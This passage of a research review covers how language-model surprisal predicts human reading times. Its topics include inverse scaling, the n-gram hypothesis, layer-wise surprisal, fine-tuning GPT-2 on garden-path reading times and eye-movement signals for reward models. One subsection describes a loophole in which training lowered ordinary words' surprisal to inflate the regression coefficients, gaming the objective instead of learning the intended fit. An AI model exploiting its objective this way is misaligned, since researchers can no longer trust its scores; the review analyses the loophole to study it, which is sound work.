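Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, ran a similar experiment in Chinese. They trained models of five sizes on the same 30 billion tokens and tested 40 checkpoints of each on three eye-tracking corpora. Two earlier studies had found no reliable effect of surprisal on Chinese reading times, but Zhu and colleagues found one in all three corpora. They found inverse scaling in only two of them.

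The table shows how much surprisal raised the total log-likelihood of gaze durations late in training. The totals depend on the size of the corpus, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Corpus | Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN | Detective novel | 990 | 1,086 | 1,206 | 1,249 | 1,322 |
| HKP | News reports | 221 | 237 | 227 | 179 | 170 |
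| MECO | Encyclopaedic passages | 99 | 82 | 81 | 54 | 28 |

For the news reports, the fit of every model except the smallest peaked after 0.2 to 2.5 billion tokens and then declined, much as in English. For the novel, fit reached a plateau and the largest model was the best, so inverse scaling is evidently common but not universal. Zhu and colleagues can't explain why the results for the novel were different. It is the only story among the three texts, but it also differs from the others in its readers and in many other ways.

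Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, looked for the same pattern in brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity by several seconds. They used surprisal from 17 models to predict activity in the brain's language regions, in one dataset from 78 people listening to stories and another from small groups reading short passages. Surprisal from larger models gave significantly worse predictions on both datasets.

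The trend was less regular than for reading times, perhaps because brain recordings are noisier. When Lin and Schuler averaged the passage data across participants, the decline was no longer significant. Their baseline predictors didn't include word frequency, so part of the decline may occur because larger models' surprisals are less closely related to frequency.

### Do models know too much and forget too little?

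Oh and Linzen argue that large models fit reading times poorly because they predict text better than people can. They trace this to two kinds of memory.

The first is long-term memory of the training text. A child who grows up with English encounters at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3's developers trained it on up to 15 trillion. Large models can also memorize a passage after a few exposures. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", such a model gives "Tupelo" a high probability. Many readers never learned this fact or have forgotten it, so they slow down at a word that has almost no surprisal for the model. An analysis of reading times found this mismatch for proper names in general, and it was worse for larger models.

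The second is short-term memory of the text so far. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which can use any earlier word in their context as easily as the last one. When a passage repeats, they assign the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People guess those words less accurately, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the passage word for word.

Oh and Linzen describe the evidence as preliminary because most of it comes from correlations in ordinary texts. They propose testing what readers know about a subject and then measuring how fast they read about it. If the explanation is right, a model could get a higher reading-time reward by assigning higher surprisal to obscure names, facts and repetitions. That would bring its predictions closer to readers' expectations but make it worse at predicting text.

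### The n-gram hypothesis

In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose instead that reading times depend mainly on simple n-gram statistics, such as how often a word follows the one before it. Early in training, a language model's predictions resemble word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, then trigram probabilities, and they later move away from all three. In Pythia, the resemblance to bigrams and trigrams peaks around step 1,000, where Oh and Schuler found the best fit to reading times.

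Michaelov and Levy first tested n-grams directly, using counts from six text collections that ranged from tens of billions to trillions of tokens. Word frequency and bigram surprisal correlated most strongly with reading times in the Provo corpus, trigrams correlated less strongly, and longer n-grams were weaker still. Frequencies and bigrams from larger collections did no worse than those from smaller ones, so they showed no inverse scaling.

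They then turned to neural models and calculated two numbers for each checkpoint:

- **Bigram-likeness** is the correlation between the model's surprisals and bigram surprisals.
- The other number is the correlation between the model's surprisals and reading times.

If the hypothesis is right, these two numbers should rise and fall together. Michaelov and Levy tested this with ten Pythia models, Open GPT-2 (a replication of the small and medium GPT-2), and 22 Gemstone models of various widths and depths. Besides Provo, they used GECO, in which 14 people read an Agatha Christie novel. The table shows how strongly the two numbers correlate across checkpoints for gaze duration, along with the same calculation for frequency and trigrams.

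| Models | Reading data | Likeness to frequency | Likeness to bigrams | Likeness to trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Provo | 0.743 | 0.993 | 0.952 |
| Pythia | GECO | 0.377 | 0.967 | 0.957 |
| Open GPT-2 | Provo | 0.772 | 0.989 | 0.918 |
| Open GPT-2 | GECO | 0.643 | 0.974 | 0.945 |
| Gemstone | Provo | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.959 |
| Gemstone | GECO | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.970 |

These high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because successive checkpoints of one model are not independent, and anything else that peaked at the same point in training would also correlate with the fit to reading times. The analysis also doesn't remove the effects of word length and frequency. Rare words tend to have high bigram surprisal, so a model that resembles bigrams will partly track frequency. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because similarity to frequency predicted the fit much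 less well than similarity to bigrams for Pythia and Open GPT-2, but for the Gemstone models the two predicted it almost equally well.

In a stricter test, Zhu and colleagues compared how closely each checkpoint resembled an n-gram model with how much its surprisal improved predictions of reading times beyond word length and frequency. For the Chinese news reports, checkpoints that were more like trigram models predicted reading times better, at every model size and on every measure. The same was mostly true for the encyclopaedic passages. For the novel, the relation was negative for all but the smallest model.

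The problem is clearest in the largest model, whose correlation with trigram surprisal fell by 0.19 from its peak for both the news and the novel. Its fit to gaze durations fell by 27% for the news but only 1% for the novel. So moving away from n-grams is not enough to worsen the fit. The story itself can't be the reason, because GECO-CN uses a Chinese translation of the novel in GECO, and the English results for that novel followed the n-gram pattern. The trigram probabilities came from Wikipedia, which may be a poor match for Chinese fiction.

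### Why would the eyes follow simple statistics?

Michaelov and Levy base their argument on the timing of eye movements. Readers spend less than 250 milliseconds on an average word, and they need at least 110 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement. If someone looks at "old" for 250 milliseconds, takes 40 to move to "garden" and looks at that for 250, they must start preparing to leave "garden" about 430 milliseconds after first seeing "old". Michaelov and Levy put the maximum for this interval at 450 milliseconds.

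At that moment, the brain is still at an early stage of processing "old". Between 300 and 500 milliseconds after a word appears, electrodes on the scalp pick up a response called the N400, which researchers associate with activating what the reader knows about the word. The responses they associate with fitting a word into the sentence come later. The decision to leave "garden" therefore can't depend on a complete understanding of "old garden". But the reader has already identified "old", and a bigram prediction requires only the previous word.

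This argument is persuasive for the most recent word but not for the words before it. The reader has had time to understand the earlier part of the sentence, so a prediction could combine that understanding with just the identity of the last word. Michaelov and Levy accept that earlier context can matter, but they expect its effect to be hard to detect in ordinary, coherent text. The argument also can't explain Lin and Schuler's results for people who listened to stories, because listeners don't have to decide when to move their eyes.

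Michaelov and Levy's claim is about what shapes reading times, and they do not say that people predict only from n-grams. They cite other work in which models trained on more text predict other measures of language processing better. People may well use much richer predictions to understand what they read.

### What would the reward favour?

The reading-time reward accounts for word frequency but not for bigram statistics, so a model could get a higher reward by relying less on distant words. In an example with invented numbers, "teeth" follows "his" once in every 1,000 cases, which is a surprisal of 10 bits, but GPT-2 gives it a probability of 1/2, or 1 bit, in "The boy went upstairs to brush his teeth". If people read the word at a speed that corresponds to 4 bits, training will raise its surprisal. A model that relied less on distant words, such as "brush", would make this kind of correction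 in many sentences at once.

The models that Kiegeland and colleagues trained would probably have fitted reading times better if they had become shallower. Before training, the small GPT-2 fitted best and the large one worst on all three corpora, which suggests that they were already past the point where better text prediction helps. Their perplexity rose after training, as it would if they had become shallower, but many other changes would also raise it. Measuring how closely the models' surprisals match bigram surprisals before and after training on reading times would be a more direct test, but Kiegeland and colleagues didn't report this.

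How much a model could gain is also unclear. In Michaelov and Levy's direct test, bigram surprisal correlated with gaze duration about as strongly as frequency alone, and the reward already removes the effect of frequency. But they cite later work by Oh and Schuler in which adding frequency and bigram surprisal to the regression helped more for language models that predicted text better. This suggests that strong models' surprisals lack some information that these simple statistics provide.

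A model can become too shallow, even if only reading-time fit matters. Riccio and Maturo tested ten models on eight English datasets, with bigram surprisal among the baseline predictors. Surprisal from the models' final output still improved the predictions in 79 of the 80 model-dataset combinations. A model that had turned into a bigram model would lose this advantage.

Adding bigram surprisal to the reward's regression would remove the incentive to imitate bigram statistics. This would be an improvement if only readers' eye movements, and not their expectations, depend on such shallow statistics. But if readers' expectations really are shallow while they read, the change would remove part of what the model is supposed to learn.

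### Do human-like memory limits help?

If models predict reading times poorly because their memory is too good, giving them a worse memory should help. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* tests this idea. The researchers trained small transformers on 10 million or 100 million words, more than half of them from transcribed speech. In half of the models, access to earlier words faded with distance. Each of these models had a counterpart with perfect memory that started from the same random parameters and processed the same text in the same order.

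When fading began immediately, the models got worse at predicting text and made many spelling errors. The researchers then let the models keep the last ten tokens, or about seven words, intact before fading began. These models predicted text slightly better than otherwise identical models without fading, with a perplexity 1% to 2% lower, and scored one to two percentage points higher on the BLiMP grammar test. But their surprisals predicted reading times worse, on both Natural Stories and Dundee and with both amounts of training text.

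Neither main explanation for inverse scaling accounts for this result. The amount of training text can't be the reason, because the twins had processed the same text equally often. Memorizing rare words would have made their predicted reading times too short, but the researchers found no sign that this caused the difference. The n-gram hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with the result, because if only the last word or two mattered, weaker access to words more than seven back should not have made the predictions worse. However, forgetting during training also changes what a model learns, so the missing context may not be the direct cause.

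Two earlier studies found that a preference for recent words improves a model's fit to reading times. In one, the researchers tuned the strength of the preference on reading times, and the best setting was very weak. In the other, the improvement came from a more flexible method that differs between parts of the model and covers many more words than human working memory does.

The broadest comparison so far, *Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such improvements depend on the details. It tested several ways of limiting attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier words, using models with two or four layers, three training texts and six reading-time corpora. Some limits depended on how far back a word was, and others on the words in between, as in theories of memory where similar words interfere with each other.

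No limit significantly improved the fit to reading times over an ordinary transformer in any of the six combinations of model size and training text. The limits that depended on the words in between did best in five of the six, but not by a significant margin. Models that could attend only to the last two, three or five tokens in each layer fitted significantly worse in all six. These models are not strict n-gram models, because stacking layers lets them use information from tokens outside the window. A model with two layers and a window of two tokens can use three tokens to predict the next, and one with four layers and a window of five can use 17.

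These results show that making a model shallower doesn't always improve its fit to reading times, but they don't refute the n-gram hypothesis for large models. Among Bu and colleagues' models, those with lower perplexity fitted reading times better, so they had not reached the point where the trend reverses. Models this small may still need more context to predict as well as people do, while a large model may already use too much.

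If a more human-like mechanism gets a worse score, the mechanism may not be very human-like after all. People's forgetting depends on what the words are as well as on how long ago they read them, and memory that fades at a fixed rate ignores this. Another possible explanation is that adding one human-like part to an otherwise unhuman system makes its output less human. A model with a person's memory but a small fraction of a person's experience may not have a person's expectations. Either way, how well a model predicts reading times is a poor guide to whether any particular mechanism inside it resembles a reader's, even when training has improved the predictions.

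### Better predictors inside the model

A transformer computes its prediction through a series of layers (12 in the small GPT-2), each of which revises the previous layer's internal representation. Normally, the model converts only the last layer's representation into word probabilities. The logit lens applies this conversion to an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, because earlier layers encode information somewhat differently from the last one.

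Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used these methods to calculate surprisal at every layer of 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. The table shows some of their logit-lens results as average reading-time fit in hundredths of a nat. In the Maze task, people see two words at a time and choose the one that plausibly continues the sentence.

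| Data | Layers 20–40% of the way through | Last fifth of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dundee, gaze duration | 1.78 | 1.04 |
| ZuCo, gaze duration | 3.54 | 0.98 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 2.38 | 0.71 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 0.43 | 3.18 |

On Dundee, the earlier layers fitted reading times 70% better than the last ones. Training on reading times improved the fit on Dundee by 33% to 55%, so for some models, taking the prediction from an earlier layer might achieve as much without this training. This comparison is rough because many of the models whose layers were compared are much larger than the ones Kiegeland and colleagues trained, so their final outputs probably fitted worse to begin with.

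When Kuribayashi and colleagues used the best layer of each model, larger models generally fitted reading times as well as smaller ones or better. Picking the best layer on the same data used to measure fit favours large models somewhat, since they have more layers. But in most of the billion-parameter models, a large share of the internal layers beat the best final-layer result from the same family, so a few layers that happened to fit well can't explain the result. Inverse scaling may therefore be limited to the models' final output.

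The early layers' advantage may be another instance of the n-gram result, because their surprisals were the most similar to bigram surprisals and the similarity weakened steadily towards the output. The differences between tasks also fit Michaelov and Levy's timing argument. The slower Maze responses were better predicted by later layers, which use more context, and so was the N400 in most datasets.

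These results don't hold for every model. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) found that surprisal usually predicted reading times best when it came from the last layers. The main model had 1.3 billion parameters, and the small GPT-2 showed the same pattern. For the small models used in reading-time training, the final output may already predict reading times almost as well as the best layer.

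Tsipidi and colleagues also predicted reading times directly from the internal representations, which in their main model consist of 2,048 numbers per layer. In English, early layers predicted first fixation duration and gaze duration better than surprisal did, although their improvement over the baseline predictors for gaze duration in Provo was not statistically significant. Surprisal did better for total reading time in Provo. Results in Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish were mixed. Representations this large can encode a word's identity, grammar and meaning as well as its probability, so the early layers' success doesn't show that they contain more human-like expectations.

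Riccio and Maturo asked whether it matters how early in the layers a model's prediction settles. They measured this with a word's resolution depth, which is the average position of the layer-to-layer changes in its surprisal, weighted by the size of each change. Position runs from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end. Suppose a model has four layers, and two words both start at 14 bits and end at 6. If the first word's surprisal falls to 8 in the first layer and 6 in the second, then stays there, its resolution depth is 0.19. If the second word's surprisal stays at 14 for two layers, then falls to 12 in the third and 6 in the fourth, its resolution depth is 0.81.

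People spent longer on words that the models resolved late, and on the words after them, than on equally surprising words that the models resolved early. The late words were more often short and common, such as "and" or "in". Riccio and Maturo suggest that the wider context determines these words because the nearby words don't. The effect is very small. Resolution depth improved the fit about 2% as much as surprisal did, and the gain varied so much between datasets that its average was not significantly above zero.

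If the effect is real, two words with the same final surprisal can take different amounts of time to read. The reading-time reward uses only the final surprisal, so a model could fit this difference only by making the late words less probable, even if readers expected both equally.

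## Can reading-time training reproduce the difficulty of misleading sentences?

Most readers stumble at the end of Hale's garden-path sentence, "The horse raced past the barn fell", because they have assumed that the horse was doing the racing. They don't have this trouble with "The horse that was raced past the barn fell". The extra time readers spend around "fell" in the first version is called the garden-path effect. Surprisal theory predicts this effect because "fell" is less probable in the first version, but the surprisals of ordinary language models are far too small to account for its size.

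Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, measured the effect in a self-paced reading experiment with 2,000 people. They wrote 24 sentence pairs for each of three constructions. The table gives the extra time people spent on "relatively", the word after the one that reveals the structure, where the effect was largest.

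| Construction | Misleading version | Clear version | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative | The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm | 202 ms |
| Missing comma | When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | When the girl attacked, the lamb remained relatively calm | 150 ms |
| Missing "that" | The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl found that the lamb remained relatively calm | 64 ms |

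The same people also read 40 ordinary sentences, which Huang and colleagues used to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time. According to surprisal theory, the same rate should hold in misleading sentences. With surprisal from the small GPT-2, that rate predicted a slowdown of 7 milliseconds for the reduced relatives, but the measured slowdown was 202 milliseconds. The predictions also did not match the order of difficulty of the three constructions.

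*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives a simplified version of this calculation. GPT-2's surprisal is about 4 bits higher in the misleading version of the reduced relatives, and each bit adds about 2 milliseconds of reading time, so the predicted slowdown is about 8 milliseconds. People slowed down by more than 300 milliseconds over the critical word and the two after it.

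### Different expectations or a separate repair?

Huang and colleagues see two possible explanations, which could both be true. People's expectations may differ from a language model's, making "remained" far more surprising to a reader than to GPT-2. Readers may also perform an extra step, called reanalysis. If they can keep only a few possible structures in mind, they drop the unlikely ones early. When "remained" fits none of the structures they kept, they have to build a new one from their memory of the sentence. The time this takes need not depend on how improbable the word was.

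Readers' answers to comprehension questions suggest that they do lose the correct structure. After sentences like the first in the table, Huang and colleagues asked questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" For reduced relatives, people answered 44% of the questions correctly, which is worse than guessing.

But reanalysis can't be the only reason the predictions are too small. The experiment also included plain grammatical errors, such as "the doctors stops". These slowed people down by 57 milliseconds, about seven times as much as the models predicted, although no alternative structure would make the sentence grammatical.

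Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested whether a limit on the number of structures could explain the gap without a separate repair step. They used recurrent neural network grammars, language models that build explicit sentence structures as they go, and let them keep between 1 and 1,000 structures at a time. Keeping between 2 and 10 generally produced the largest garden-path effects, but these were still far smaller than people's. For ordinary sentences, however, the models fitted reading times better when they kept more structures.

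The effects were still too small even when Timkey, Dillon and Linzen removed every correct structure. They explain that the models give "remained" too much probability even under the wrong structure, where it is ungrammatical. They conclude that something like reanalysis must supplement surprisal. Their result counts against a simple memory limit, but it leaves open whether a model that gave ungrammatical words much lower probabilities could produce the full effect.

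### Training GPT-2 on garden-path sentences

Yoshida and colleagues tried to create such a model by adapting Kiegeland and colleagues' method. They trained GPT-2 small, medium and large on the reading times that Huang and colleagues had collected. They ran the training 23 times, each time holding out one sentence pair from each construction for testing. The training sentences in each run totaled about 1,645 words on average and shared neither the misleading verbs nor the critical words with the test sentences.

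The test used a new regression, which was fitted to 39 ordinary sentences using the trained model's surprisals and then applied to the held-out garden-path sentences. The small GPT-2 gave the best results. The table shows how much of the human slowdown it reproduced on the word after the critical one.

| Construction | Before training | Trained on all three constructions | Trained on this construction only |
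|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative | 7% | 73% | 67% |
| Missing "that" | 19% | 83% | 73% |
| Missing comma | 15% | 73% | 54% |

After training on all three constructions, the model also ranked them correctly by difficulty. It can't have memorized the critical words, because the test sentences contained different ones. It could still have learned the form of these sentences, since every pair in a construction follows much the same pattern.

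A stricter test is to train on one construction and test on another. Training on reduced relatives alone raised the predicted slowdown for a missing "that" from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds, and for a missing comma from 18.1 to 48.9. The percentages in the table imply that the human slowdowns in this analysis were about 50 and 120 milliseconds. The model's prediction was therefore about right for a missing "that" but only 40% of the human slowdown for a missing comma. The model had evidently learned something general about verbs that force readers to revise a sentence's structure, but not how much harder one kind of sentence is than another.

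Training on garden-path sentences also improved the fit to ordinary reading times for all three model sizes on all three corpora tested. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) report in *surprisal is Not a Theory* that the maintainers of one of these corpora, Natural Stories, announced in May 2025 that the reading times in its original release were shifted by one word. Yoshida and colleagues don't state which version they used, but the result doesn't depend on it, since the fit also improved on the other two corpora.

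### Did the models keep their abilities?

Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the models' general abilities were "largely preserved". The table shows perplexity on Natural Stories and accuracy on BLiMP, the grammar test.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | BLiMP before | BLiMP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 53 | 80 | 82.1% | 80.3% |
| Medium | 44 | 59 | 82.7% | 82.2% |
| Large | 39 | 77 | 83.6% | 80.7% |

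One of their reasons is that the losses were comparable to those in Kiegeland and colleagues' experiments, but the losses in both studies could be large. They also point out that perplexity stayed well below 50,257, the value for a model that gives every word piece in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability, and that BLiMP accuracy stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing. Both standards are very easy to meet. A model could lose everything it had learned except how common each word is and still have a perplexity far below 50,257.

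Before training, the large GPT-2, which has over six times as many parameters as the small one, predicted each word piece of Natural Stories better by an average of 0.44 bits. Training made the small model's predictions worse by 0.59 bits per word piece, more than the original difference between the two models. After training, the large model predicted text much worse than the small one had before training, although its perplexity varied widely between runs.

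The loss in grammar was small. The small GPT-2's score on BLiMP fell from 32 to 30 percentage points above chance. The claim is therefore fair for grammatical knowledge but not for predicting text. Yoshida and colleagues didn't test the use of long contexts or the variety of generated text, both of which got worse in Kiegeland and colleagues' experiments.

### A loophole in the objective

During training, Yoshida and colleagues fitted the regression coefficients only to ordinary words and then applied them to the critical words too. This follows surprisal theory, which requires the same coefficients for all words. But it also created a loophole, which they describe in a footnote. In early experiments, the model lowered the surprisal of the ordinary words, which raised the coefficients and therefore the predicted times for the critical words.

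Suppose, using invented numbers, that four ordinary words have surprisals of 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits, and people read them in 308, 316, 324 and 332 milliseconds. The line that best fits these times starts at 300 milliseconds and rises by 4 milliseconds per bit. For a critical word with a surprisal of 12 bits, the line predicts 348 milliseconds, but people take 540. The table compares three ways to improve the prediction. The error is the squared difference between predicted and actual reading times, averaged over the five words.

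| Change to the model | Slope (ms per bit) | Surprisal of critical word (bits) | Predicted time (ms) | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12 | 348 | 7,373 | 0 |
| Halve the ordinary surprisals | 8 | 12 | 396 | 4,147 | 1,600 |
| Divide the ordinary surprisals by 5 | 20 | 12 | 540 | 0 | 25,600 |
| Multiply the critical surprisal by 5 | 4 | 60 | 540 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the ordinary surprisals by 5 removes the error without changing the probability of the critical word, but it makes the model assign far too much probability to the ordinary words. For example, the probability of the word that had 8 bits of surprisal rises from 0.4% to 33%. This change is easy to learn from a small set of repeated sentences, because ordinary language-model training already lowers the surprisal of the words in a text.

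Yoshida and colleagues responded by adding the penalty in the last column, which is 100 times the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients from their values before training. Dividing the ordinary surprisals by 5 now scores much worse than leaving the model alone, and making the critical word more surprising scores best. But even with the penalty, halving the ordinary surprisals gives a total of 5,747, which is still better than the 7,373 for no change.

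Kiegeland and colleagues' reward doesn't have this loophole because they fit the regression and measure its error on the same words. The best line through all five words in the example rises by 22 milliseconds per bit, so a steeper line would increase the error. Training can still improve the fit by moving the critical word's surprisal further from the others, but that strengthens the correlation between surprisal and reading time, which is what the reward measures.

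Yoshida and colleagues don't report the coefficients after training, so it is unclear how much the loophole contributed to the published results. After training, the small GPT-2 reproduced 73% of the slowdown for reduced relatives, up from 7%. If the coefficients stayed the same, the difference in surprisal between the two versions must have grown about tenfold, from roughly 4 bits to roughly 40. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 in the clear version would then have a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵ in the misleading one. If the difference grew less than this, larger coefficients must account for the rest.

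Perplexity rose, so the model did not simply become more confident about ordinary text. But flatter predictions can raise average surprisal while reducing the differences between words. Smaller differences would increase the coefficients, as would a stronger correlation with reading times. Publishing the coefficients and the surprisals of the critical words would settle the question.

### Can the method fit any kind of difficulty?

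If this training could make a language model reproduce any slowdown at all, its success with garden-path sentences would reveal little about prediction. Yoshida and colleagues therefore tried it on a difficulty that they thought surprisal should not explain. They used pairs such as these:

- The reporter that the senator attacked …
- The reporter that attacked the senator …

In self-paced reading, people take longer on "attacked" in the first sentence, which has an object relative clause, than in the second, which has a subject relative clause. Surprisal theory usually predicts the opposite, because the extra words before the verb make the verb easier to predict. The most common explanation is that connecting "attacked" with "the reporter" across a greater distance puts more demand on memory.

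Yoshida and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 24 such pairs. They left the surprisals of preceding words out of the regression, so that a surprising noun couldn't account for slow reading of the verb after it. Before training, the three models on average predicted a speed-up equal to 13% of the human slowdown. After training, the best model, the large GPT-2, predicted 22% of the slowdown. The fit to ordinary reading times fell in seven of the nine combinations of model and corpus, and BLiMP accuracy fell by three to six percentage points.

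This is weak evidence that the method has limits. The training had to reverse the effect, whereas for garden-path sentences it only had to enlarge an effect the models already predicted. Without the preceding words, the regression also had fewer ways to fit the slowdown. The best result came from the largest model, so a larger one might do better. Yoshida and colleagues leave open whether more data would remove the limitation.

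It is also uncertain whether memory causes the slowdown at the verb. Huang and colleagues warn that the slowdown could be spillover from "the senator", and eye tracking supports this caution. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, found that readers of object relative clauses looked back more often from "the" and from the noun, but slightly less often from the verb.

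A better test would use slowdowns that no theory predicts. Researchers could, for example, swap the reading times of the misleading and clear versions and train a model on the swapped times. If the model learned the reversed pattern equally well and applied it to new sentences, its success with the real pattern would provide very little evidence about human expectations.

### Evidence from rereading

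Self-paced reading hides the earlier words, so it can't show whether people slow down because a word is unexpected or because they want to go back. Timkey and colleagues therefore recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading Huang and colleagues' sentences. They separated cases where the reader's eyes moved on after the critical word from cases where the eyes jumped back, and compared both with predictions based on 409 sets of surprisals from language models. The table shows the averages at the critical word for the three garden-path constructions.

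| Measure | Increase in people | Closest prediction from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before moving on | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Rate of jumping back | 92% | 8% |
| Time until passing the word, after jumping back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Ordinary language models predicted the slowdown about right when readers kept going, but greatly underestimated how often readers went back and how long they spent rereading. Models that were better at predicting text predicted even smaller garden-path effects. Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal explains normal reading, even of difficult words, while rereading reflects the separate effort of detecting or repairing a mistake.

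This seriously challenges the idea that the models' only problem is wrong probabilities. If they had given the critical word too high a probability, they should have underestimated the slowdown both for readers who reread and for those who moved on. A model with a tenfold larger surprisal difference would match the rereading better, but it would probably predict a slowdown of more than 100 milliseconds for readers who moved on, instead of 17. Yoshida and colleagues did not test their trained models on eye movements, and doing so would be the most informative next experiment.

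Supporters of surprisal theory could reply that the two groups of cases differ in more than eye movements. Readers may have moved on when they happened to have the correct structure in mind, which made the word less surprising to them. In that case, a single probability for each word is too simple, but a separate repair process isn't necessary.

Timkey and colleagues also compared words with the same surprisal. Among words with a GPT-2 surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, readers who jumped back took 802 milliseconds to get past the following word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in garden-path sentences. Replacing the straight line with a curve couldn't account for this difference, because any rule that converts GPT-2's surprisal into time predicts the same time for both.

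*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) offers a reason why equally surprising words could differ in difficulty. Surprisal can be split into how much the word changes the reader's beliefs about the sentence's structure and how surprising the word still is once the structure is known. Suppose a reader gives the correct structure a probability of 1/64, and the next word is possible only with that structure, where it has a probability of 1/4. Its surprisal is 6 + 2 = 8 bits, of which 6 come from the change in beliefs about the structure. An odd word in a simple sentence can also have a surprisal of 8 bits without changing those beliefs.

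Zhou and colleagues calculate only the structural part, using a program that assigns probabilities to sentence structures without the words. They report that this part fits reading times for garden-path sentences better than surprisal does. If they are right, a language model trained on these reading times has to represent the difficulty of changing structures as if it were the improbability of a word. The model could then predict the times well while giving "remained" a much lower probability than any reader does.

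### Could any reading times contradict surprisal theory?

Yoshida and colleagues call their result an existence proof because it shows that a language model can account for most of the garden-path effect through surprisal alone. This undermines the argument that, since existing models fail to predict the effect, it must have another cause. But they also worry that no experiment can prove surprisal theory wrong if researchers can train a model to have whatever probabilities fit the data. The theory requires only that *some* set of probabilities predicts reading effort.

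Cotterell (2026) shows in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* that this problem exists even without training. For any pattern of difficulty, there is a language model whose surprisals match it. This model gives each possible next word a probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus its difficulty. If three words have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%, and their surprisals are 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits. Each surprisal is 0.19 bits below the word's difficulty, and a baseline that may differ between contexts absorbs this difference.

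Real data are even easier to match, because a reading experiment usually records the time for only one word in each context. A model can fit any set of such times exactly if the baseline is shorter than every recorded time, each word read has the surprisal its time requires, and the remaining probability goes to words that nobody read.

For most of the theory's history, researchers avoided this problem by taking probabilities from text. Cotterell points out that this made the theory testable, because the theory then implied that better models of text should predict reading times better. Inverse scaling contradicts that prediction. Cotterell, who co-wrote Kiegeland and colleagues' paper, describes training on reading times as the extreme case of choosing a model to fit the data the theory is supposed to explain.

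Yoshida and colleagues' result is still informative despite the proof. The proof guarantees that some model fits any reading times already collected, but not that a model trained on some sentences will predict the times for others. Their model did, including for constructions and ordinary texts that were not in the training data. The slowdowns therefore follow regularities that a language model can learn and express as word probabilities. However, predicting more reading times can't show whether readers have those probabilities.

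Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object more broadly to treating a good fit as an explanation. They compared GPT-2 with two other language models of similar size, Pythia and RoBERTa. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92, but the two models reached them very differently from layer to layer. The fault in Natural Stories supports a similar point, because researchers had reported successful fits for years while the reading times belonged to the neighbouring words. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues want researchers to justify treating a model as a plausible account of a reader before they use its surprisals.

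Cotterell agrees that researchers need such a justification but doubts that the opacity of language models is the problem. Any theory about what the mind computes has to be tested with some particular model, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues don't define what makes a model a black box. Cotterell thinks the probabilities should come from facts about readers, such as the limits of their working memory, that researchers can establish without reading times.

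Yoshida and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to restrict where the probabilities may come from, for example by allowing only models trained on as much text as a person encounters. A strict version would rule out training on reading times, so their own model could no longer count as support for the theory. The second is to require that readers actually hold several sentence structures in mind, each with its own probability, and to look for those structures in the brain. Reanalysis and surprisal would then be competing explanations, because a reader who already had the correct structure in mind would not need to build it after reaching "fell".

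## How do reward models use eye movements as evidence of preference?

Eye movements can also help train language models to write responses that people prefer. This depends on whether the way someone reads a response gives a clue to what they think of it, and the model need not expect the same words as a reader. The idea predates ChatGPT. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) suggested recording where people look while they judge a program's behaviour, because this might help explain their judgements. Such work is still rare. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis (2025), in *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models*, list 23 studies that add eye movements or similar signals to language models, and only two of them aim to match human preferences.

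Most of this work involves reward models. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer gives a response a single score instead of predicting the next word. For each pair of responses that people have compared, training minimizes

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^−(r₊ − r₋)) ],

where r₊ is the score of the preferred response and r₋ the score of the rejected one. The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer the first response. A reward model's accuracy is the share of new pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

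### Adding predicted eye movements

Preference datasets normally contain no eye movements. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) therefore used two existing models that predict how long people will look at each word in a text. They converted these predictions into the same format as the reward model's word representations, then either placed them before the text's representations or added them to those representations. For comparison, they trained otherwise identical reward models without the predictions.

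The table shows accuracy on OASST1, a set of conversations written and rated by volunteers, and HelpSteer2, a set of responses rated for helpfulness. The ranges cover the different ways of predicting eye movements and adding them to the reward model.

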